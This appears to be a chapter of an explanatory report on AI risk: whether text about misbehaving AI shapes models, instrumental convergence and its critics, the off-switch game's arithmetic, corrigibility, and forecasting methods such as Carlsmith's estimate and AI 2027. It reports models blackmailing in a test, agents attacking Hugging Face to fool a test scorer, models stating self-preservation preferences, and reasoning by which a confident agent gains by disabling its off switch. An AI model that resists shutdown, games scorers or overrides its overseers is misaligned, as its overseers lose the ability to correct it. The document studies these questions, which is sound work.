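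Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The result means less for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic had trained them on similar scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models from several companies still misbehaved in other simulations.

### Taking the text out

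Tice, Radmard and colleagues had already run an experiment closer to the missing one in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models.

One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text after a filter removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 negatively, about 9% of the total. Other models learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of their training data. The AIs behaved badly in some of these documents and well in others. The invented documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

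The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between a harmful action and an acceptable one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The table gives the share of harmful choices on the main set of questions. For the last column, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

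| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices before post-training | Harmful choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added only in the last tenth | 67% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 31% is the best evidence so far that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. It doesn't show that fiction is the cause, because the filter removed news and research as well as novels.

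The rise from 45% to 51% is less impressive because 51% is hard to distinguish from guessing, which would produce the harmful choice half the time. The rate did not rise on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The documents had a much clearer effect when the model read them late in training, with harmful choices reaching 67% on the first set of questions and 60% on the second.

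After post-training, surprisingly, the model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. But the model trained on such text only late behaved worse. The same kind of text can apparently help or harm depending on when it appears in training, so takeover stories may not always make AI behave worse.

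Stories about good AI also did less here than at Anthropic. Adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than adding the short documents about high-stakes choices. Much of a novel is scenery and plot, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a raft trip to a decision about how to design its successor. If friendly novels have so little effect on a model of this size, frightening ones may have little effect too, though nobody has tested that.

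All these results come from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. A small model's choice between two written options is quite different from a capable agent's decision to send a blackmail letter.

### Self-preservation without HAL

A model might resist shutdown even if it hadn't learned to do so from stories about AI. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* argues, as Stuart Russell did, that such behaviour can be a side effect of pursuing goals competently. Claude's reasoning in the blackmail test fits this argument well. In one version, the researchers had given Claude the goal of serving American interests, and it reasoned that it couldn't do so if it were decommissioned. But Claude's training text probably included Russell's argument, so we can't tell whether Claude worked this out itself or repeated what it had read.

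Training models to describe themselves in a certain way can also make them self-protective. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), models trained on plain statements about what they are, with no goals or preferences included, then stated preferences for protecting and spreading themselves. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarises similar work by Chua and colleagues, in which models trained on claims of consciousness expressed sadness about being shut down but remained cooperative on practical tasks.

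Both results could come from stories about conscious machines or from stories about people. Nearly every character in fiction or history would rather stay alive, and a model could learn this from *Robinson Crusoe* without any text about HAL. Other researchers could test this fairly inexpensively, because Tice and colleagues have released their models, including the one trained on very little text about AI. They could train that model on the same self-descriptions. If it became just as self-protective, stories about AI would be an unlikely cause.

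The influence of pretraining may also be shrinking. A LessWrong reader replying to *The persona selection model* suggested that developers' growing use of reinforcement learning may distort the character a model learned from text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, mostly to try to fool a test's scorer, may be an example.

### Should people write less about takeover?

If text about dangerous AI can make AI more dangerous, people who warn about a takeover might be helping to cause one. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), called for experiments on this possibility and for quick action if the effect proved strong. His essay helped inspire the pretraining experiment.

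Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with the essay's claims but asked Turner to add a prominent disclaimer. He thought developers should deal with the problem when they choose their training data, and that people must remain free to discuss how AI could go wrong. Turner doubted that self-censorship would make much difference among trillions of training tokens. Kokotajlo also feared people would use the idea to mock anyone who gave a warning. Elon Musk's response to Anthropic's findings fourteen months later was at least partly mocking. He wrote, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then, "Maybe me too."

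Another reader of the essay thought that writers on AI risk did have a responsibility to keep their work out of training data, for instance by asking website owners to block the programs that collect it. This would take little effort, but no such method is foolproof.

Kokotajlo was right that developers, rather than novelists, should act. In the pretraining experiment, about 5 billion tokens of text about misbehaving AI, the equivalent of more than 30,000 novels, raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%. A tenth as much text had a larger effect late in training, but only developers choose the text used at that stage.

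Staying silent about misbehaving AI would also do serious harm, because it would mean withholding true reports of misbehaving agents, such as the ones OpenAI has published, that other developers and governments need to read. Adding examples of AI behaving well is a better option. It worked much better than removing text about AI, though it lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. There is a stronger case for keeping a few technical details away from models, such as how developers monitor their written reasoning, because a model could use these to work out when someone is watching.

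Blaming the stories also means accepting much of their writers' argument. If a model will blackmail someone because it has read about machines that do this, its developers don't reliably control it, which is what many of the warnings were about.

Writers who want to help could produce more stories in which AIs behave well, which might also ease the shortage of hopeful stories that Vicsek and Pinter found in Budapest. These stories can still include danger. In many of the documents that improved the small models, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. A similar version of *2001* could keep HAL's discovery that the crew may disconnect it, but have HAL tell them what it knows, argue its case and let them decide. The film would probably be less dramatic.

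## Can long-term control be discussed without forecasting a catastrophe?

People can discuss much of the problem of long-term control without forecasting a catastrophe. The central question is what would keep an artificial agent correctable if it pursued a slightly wrong goal and could get around the people running it. The answer doesn't depend on whether or when anyone will build such an agent, though the urgency of the problem does.

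The owners of the bottle factory could face a mild form of this question. Suppose they gave their system a goal that was nearly right, so that it counts bottles made when they care about bottles sold. The mistake does little harm if they can spot it and change the goal. To do that, they need accurate reports, an off switch that works, and a system that accepts the new goal. Researchers call an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down "corrigible". "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the word this way.

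Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning was already conditional, about what people should do if they used a machine they couldn't interrupt.

### The chess robot

The usual reason to expect an agent to resist correction is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced system would protect itself, guard its goals against change and gather resources.

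In a talk that March, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. If somebody unplugs it, it can't play any more games, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will try to stop them. It will also break into other computers to copy itself, and generally behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is.

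He applied the same reasoning to changes in an agent's goals. If an arsonist made a book-loving agent want to burn books, the agent would later destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This is a problem for the factory owners, who need to change the goal.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means help achieve "a wide range of final goals" in many situations. He hoped this would let people predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even if they knew almost nothing about its final goals. He was more careful than Omohundro about survival, noting that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. He thought that keeping its goal was in a sense more fundamental. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are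 closer to his account than to the chess robot, since some of them ended their own runs to help the group.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's thesis, splits it into a weak claim, that an AI could end up with the drives he describes, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds that his paper strongly supports the weak claim. Only the strong claim is a forecast, and Omohundro made both kinds of claim. In 2008 he told his audience that the chess robot *will* resist being turned off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off".

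That sentence is hard to dispute, but *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) points out that ordinary chess programs don't meet its conditions.

### What survives the critics

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the strong claim with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. His first objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

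Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. But he found that Sia is biased towards options with more predictable results, options that lead to more choices later, and keeping its present desires.

The bias towards more choices is easiest to see in a game that offers Sia a different prize each day and ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires are random, the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so Sia will probably wait. Gallow shows that this bias is different from self-preservation with a game in which Sia can either choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias favours roulette because that path contains more choices.

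Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, which make up most of Bostrom's list. But he did find that Sia, his hypothetical AI, would be biased towards keeping its desires, which matters a great deal for whether people can correct it. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two outcomes, and somebody offers to change its desires so that it is sure to choose the first. If it refuses, it gets whichever outcome it values more, whereas accepting leaves it with a single outcome that somebody else has chosen. When the values are random, the better of two outcomes beats a single one two times in three. Gallow accepts that Sia may therefore be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change its desires. He denies that this makes catastrophe the default outcome, since Sia might also find people useful.

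In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this bias. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. They may be right about rationality, but the factory owners have to correct the system while it still judges every plan, including theirs, by the old goal.

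Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Only the last of these claims supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it is much harder to establish than the others. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

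Thorstad also asks how wrong an AI's goal has to be to cause a catastrophe. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophic AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so much that it outweighed the loss. A small mistake in the instructions can produce an error this large, as when an owner asks for bottles and forgets to mention money, but many small mistakes produce only small errors.

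Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. The best-known theorem comes from a 2021 paper by Alex Turner and several colleagues. Roughly, it compares how many possible goals favour each choice. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leads to any of nine. If the values of the ten outcomes are shuffled at random, shutting down is best only one time in ten. In this sense, "most" goals favour staying on.

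Thorstad replies by adding a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 90 outcomes, the same shuffling sends the agent there 90 times in 100. Either adding Dreamland is a remarkably easy way to prevent a takeover, or counting outcomes reveals little about what an agent will do. Thorstad leans towards the second conclusion. Training shapes an agent's values rather than shuffling them. A decent person's preference for helping an old lady across the street isn't a matter of luck, even though there are many ways to harm her and only one way to help.

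He is less convincing when he relies on language models' moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do halfway through a task, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so knowing that they were breaking the rules.

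In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may have little predictive value, because people can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The claim is therefore hard to test, since nobody has such an agent to study.

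The critics have seriously weakened the forecast that machines will seek power by default, but a modest conditional claim still holds. If an agent plans ahead, judges its plans by its present goal and understands that people may change that goal, it has some reason to stop them from doing so. Other things it cares about may outweigh that reason, so designers need to know what could reliably outweigh it.

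### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell argued in *Scientific American* that a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proposes making the robot unsure of what people want so that it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

In the game, a robot is considering a plan, such as adding a second night shift at the bottle factory. The robot aims to do what is best for the owners, but it doesn't know the plan's value to them, U. It has three options. It can go ahead without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of the values it thinks possible. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and let the owners allow it or press the switch.

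Suppose the owners know what the plan is worth to them and never choose wrongly. They will allow it if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so deferring to them is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10, the three options compare as follows:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

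The robot does best by deferring to its owners because they block the plan whenever it would hurt them. It needs no instinct for obedience, since their decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the owners are perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan might help them but might also hurt them.

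The result depends on the robot treating the owners' use of the switch as evidence. If it thought they pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth less. With a 50% chance of interruption, deferring would be worth 1, while disabling the switch and acting would be worth 2.

Real people's judgement is somewhere between perfect and random. If the owners choose wrongly with probability e, they allow a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 10%, it is worth 5. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as acting without deferring, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the owners. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

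The robot's own confidence matters just as much. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −10, and only the robot's confidence that the plan is good changes.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting | Value of deferring to people who never err | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

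In this example, the robot has a reason to defer to its owners only while they are less likely than it is to be wrong. A robot that is certain can learn nothing from them. It would neither gain nor lose by deferring to owners who never make mistakes, and if they might make even one mistake in a million, it does better by acting without them.

Even slight doubt can matter if the possible harm is large. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that a plan is worth +10 but sees a 1% chance that it is worth −500. Acting is worth 4.9, while deferring to a person who misjudges the plan with probability e is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, so the robot should defer even to people who are wrong as much as a third of the time. Designers therefore need a robot that takes small chances of disaster seriously, but it doesn't have to doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence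 justified was less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The original results on the off-switch game for fallible people relied on particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of belief and error.

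### Where the off switch could still fail

In "Corrigibility", Soares and his co-authors had tried a different approach, looking for a way to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result this achieved was an agent that is indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Such an agent won't resist shutdown to preserve itself, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and would disable it if that saved a little electricity.

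The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off, but only while it is uncertain about what they want and the switch is the best way to learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their game, the robot's only source of information is whether a person presses the switch. A real system might disable the switch, study its owners' accounts and old emails, and then decide for itself. Once it believed it had learned everything its owners could teach it, it would have no more reason to listen to them. Arbital, a website about AI alignment, calls this the "problem of fully updated deference".

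That would be fine if the system had learned the right lesson, but the programmers may have made a mistake in its starting beliefs. Suppose an error makes the factory's system assign zero probability to extra bottles harming the owners. No evidence can raise that probability, so when the owners reach for the switch, the system can only conclude that they are confused. This is a serious weakness, because people most need an off switch when the programmers have got something wrong. Carey's 2018 paper "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" concerns failures in the family of models that includes the off-switch game.

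Greater capability makes this harder. The better an agent becomes at judging plans, the more often it will be right when it disagrees with people, and the less it gains by deferring. Observers can't easily tell whether an agent's confidence is justified. The original game also assumes that the person knows what the plan is worth, but a real agent may know things its owners don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version with limited information.

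Developers can't build the game's solution directly into a language model, because they don't write the model's beliefs or its estimate of U by hand. The game is more useful as a guide to what to test. Researchers could check whether an agent becomes less willing to accept correction as it grows more confident, or whether it treats an interruption as evidence or as an obstacle. They can run both tests without deciding how likely a takeover is.

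### A robot that cleans offices

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues deliberately avoided discussing AI takeover. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligence, but they wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They thought such scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They used "accident" to mean unintended and harmful behaviour that came from poor design. Two of the six authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were giving much more alarming warnings ten years later.

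They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on finding no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to tell a sweet wrapper from somebody's phone without asking about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
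- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Obvious solutions can fail. If the designers penalise every change to the room, the robot may try to stop people from moving the furniture. If they penalise its ability to influence the room, it might smash the vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later. One standard measure of influence would also assign one bit to a button that cuts off power to a million homes, the same as a light switch.

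Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to matter more as AI systems became more autonomous, and reward hacking certainly did. The attack on Hugging Face came from the same fault as the cleaning robot's trick, on a much larger scale. Researchers could describe that fault in 2016 without foreseeing the attack.

However, their categories cover only part of the events they help to explain. They sort problems by where the technical design went wrong, so they don't easily account for managers who restart a test without understanding an earlier warning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and looks for aspects that such frameworks don't adequately address.

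Small accidents may also be a poor guide to large ones. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase doesn't usually try to stop its owner from correcting its behavior. A method that works on this robot could fail on an agent that can anticipate the correction, and the method's early success would then give people false confidence.

### Discussing extinction without predicting it

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) raised that concern about false confidence and wrote directly about human extinction. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and suggested four reasons. The problem involves so many people, living and future, that a single researcher can hardly take it on. Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant research also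 helps with smaller problems, which make easier examples. Finally, science fiction first made the idea popular and the media kept sensationalizing it, which put some academics off.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)" responds to the topic's association with science fiction by moving on to more careful analysis. It says that its main aim is not to show that extinction is likely, or that preventing it should come before everything else. It describes 29 research directions, including ways to shut systems down or hand control back to people, and discusses how each could backfire. It presents these side effects as possible outcomes that people should avoid.

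Critch and Krueger's central idea is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that people could not stop even if they all agreed to. This is a definition, so it doesn't imply that anyone will build such a system. A prepotent system need not be conscious or superintelligent. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

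They avoided relying on instrumental convergence because it seemed to assume that an AI behaves like a rational agent. Their case is therefore unaffected by much of what Gallow and Thorstad say. The approach also covers a gradual handover, in which many systems together take over decisions from people even though none of them seeks power.

They still had to make some judgements about the future, because they justified the work by arguing that an AI catastrophe was physically possible, would be extremely important if it happened, and was plausible within the century. "Plausible" is a much weaker claim than "likely", but someone who thought the danger was as unlikely as an alien invasion would still have no reason to read on.

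Conditional reasoning can also go wrong if it assumes too much. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus (2019) complains that theorists have borrowed the monster of horror fiction, which nobody can understand and which adapts to every defence. He argues that once they assume such a monster, there is no way to stop it, and they end up fighting a threat they imagined. He is right that nothing would keep an all-powerful agent correctable. A useful question has to specify what the agent can and can't do, as the off-switch game does.

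Elkus also asks who is in control. He retells a story by the security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager whose old laptop is secretly recording her because she can't afford good protection and has no time to learn about it. Engineers can make software do exactly what they intend and still fail people like her. The off-switch game leaves out the question of who is in control because it has one person with one set of interests. A perfectly corrigible bottle factory would obey its owners even if they told it to empty the town's reservoir. Critch and Krueger thought that oversight by a single person or group would not be enough for a technology that could affect everyone.

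### Which claims still need a forecast

Some claims about AI control can be discussed without forecasting a catastrophe, while others depend on how likely one is. Similarly, a fire engineer can work out how smoke would fill a stairwell without predicting a fire, but a council choosing between a second fire engine and a new school needs some idea of how often buildings burn.

| Claim | What would support it |
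|---|---|
| An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to people | Mathematics |
| Agents will sometimes cheat on a badly designed test | Experiments and incidents |
| Methods that correct today's agents will also correct much more capable ones | A prediction from limited evidence |
| Most capable agents will seek power over people | A forecast of what training will produce |
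| Work on control is urgent and should come before other problems | A forecast of dates and probabilities, and a view of what matters most |

A sceptic can accept the first two claims and support a good deal of research, much as the AAAI panel did in 2009.

Even choosing which hypothetical to study requires some judgement about likelihood, since nobody studies them all. By late 2026 that judgement was fairly easy, because agents were already pursuing goals over many steps and had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent that could keep going after people had noticed it and tried to stop it was still hypothetical.

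Russell used the example of an asteroid to argue that urgency depends on how soon the problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. The off-switch game can't establish either. Thorstad argues that the amount of political attention paid to existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. That standard is fair when a government is deciding whether to restrict a whole industry.

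Some objections to work on control are about urgency. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore compared the state of AI to the days when inventors were tinkering with flapping wings, according to Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015). If he was right, there was little reason to hurry, but his comparison is irrelevant to whether a machine that is certain of its goal would let anyone switch it off.

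## What does a detailed scenario add, and what does it cost?

A detailed scenario makes a warning about AI takeover easier to check, because critics can object to particular steps and later compare them with events. But adding details makes a scenario less likely to come true, even though it feels more likely. A short list of broad conditions is better for estimating the risk than any single scenario, and several scenarios are better than one for testing a plan.

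### Nielsen's dilemma

Sceptics understandably ask for a concrete, plausible story before they take the risk of extinction seriously. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks the request is reasonable but gives three reasons why it is hard to meet:

- If people can describe a route to extinction in detail today, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A much more capable system would see options that nobody has thought of.
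- A convincing enough warning would lead people to prevent the disaster, and it would then not come true.
- The most persuasive story would be a workable recipe for killing everyone, which responsible people don't want to write or share.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written a book on neural networks, contrasts this with Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Szilard and Einstein could explain which materials would split and why the process would run away. Even so, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said the bomb would never go off. To anyone who didn't know the new physics, it seemed impossible that bringing two inert lumps of material together could destroy a city.

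Szilard and Einstein described a mechanism without predicting the sequence of events that would lead to Hiroshima. Researchers can do the same for AI, as they did with the off-switch game, which models an agent that is too sure of its goal. Nielsen's dilemma is therefore more serious for people who want a full story than for people who want to know how control could fail.

People could also use his first reason to defend a bad argument, since anybody can claim that an imaginary danger is too clever to describe. The lack of a story shouldn't count in a warning's favour. A route that people can describe is still worth studying, because a more capable system could use it or a better one.

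### Why details persuade

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate one of two probabilities. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimates, calculated to limit the effect of extreme answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

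That can't be right, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, so the longer story seemed more plausible even though it required both events.

Their best-known example is Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. About 85% of the students they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics replied that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make the answer sensible. That objection doesn't explain the analysts' answers, because each analyst saw only one version of the question.

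Added detail makes dull stories seem more likely too, so the effect is separate from good-story bias. Yet each uncertain step lowers the chance that the whole story will come true. If a scenario has 20 steps and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 12% chance. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people rated the more detailed description as more likely when they had to say how many people out of 100 fitted each one. Someone reading about an AI takeover could similarly imagine 100 futures, estimate how many include the first event, and then estimate how many of those include the next.

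### Carlsmith's six conditions

Another way to avoid being swayed by a story is to leave out the characters and dates and give each necessary condition a probability. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He listed six conditions that would together amount to an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He estimated the probability of each condition assuming that the earlier ones had been met.

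| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
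| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the six conditions specifies a company, a weapon or a particular year before 2070, so many different stories would satisfy them all. That makes the 5% estimate much more useful than the probability of any one story.

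Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on the exact numbers. With low and high estimates for each condition, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Small changes to the estimates matter because the result is their product. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points, for example, takes the result from 5% to 12%.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In late 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking AI, so it doesn't show whether his original estimate had risen further.

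### How multiplication can mislead

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thought Carlsmith's method lowered the final probability. He argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1 in 64, and multiplying three gives 1 in 8, whatever the subject. Soares's own estimate was 77% with a three-step version of the argument and 69% with all six steps.

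Multiplying the steps' probabilities also gives the wrong answer if people forget that the steps may share a cause. Suppose half of all possible worlds are careless about AI and half are careful. Two failures each have a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Each failure is 50% likely overall, so multiplying gives 25%, but both happen in 41% of worlds. If the first failure happens, the world is probably a careless one, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to include this adjustment, though he acknowledged that it is difficult to make.

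Soares added that survival might also depend on several conditions. In his illustration, it requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). That leaves a 22.5% chance of survival, so whichever outcome has to meet all the conditions looks unlikely. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. He also pointed out that some claims do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery.

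The total risk of takeover is larger than the risk from any one route to it. If five independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. Carlsmith agreed that his 5% was a lower bound for this reason, but he would have added only a percentage point or two, because he thought his conditions covered most routes. He is probably right, since his conditions are so broad. Omitting routes is a much bigger problem for someone who multiplies the steps of one detailed story and treats the tiny result as the chance of any takeover.

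### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. One co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it engaging. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI, and in January 2027 a new model triples the pace. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything.

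*AI 2027* has two endings. In Semafor's summary, humanity doesn't survive if development continues unchecked. If the AI does what its developers want, power goes by default to a small group of technology oligarchs and American officials, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

Their stated goal was accuracy. Eli Lifland, another author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they hadn't found good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extending existing trends. They were much less sure about 2027, when AI would be speeding up AI research, and thought that year's progress could plausibly be up to five times slower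 or faster.

Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look*. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, the non-profit he runs. Neither fact shows that the scenario changed a policy.

The date in the title misled many readers. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still be 80% sure that it would not arrive that year. Alexander admitted at the time that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and that they kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining this.

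Critics challenged both the scenario's events and the model behind its dates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" also appeared in April 2025, and its argument about slow institutions counts against the speed at which the scenario's AIs transform the world. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal criticised the model used for the dates. One version assumed growth so steep that it reached infinity within a fixed time, almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The authors' next model, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had.

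### How the predictions have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the predictions they couldn't measure this way were on schedule. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions. The February figure would also have been 75% if they had averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories.

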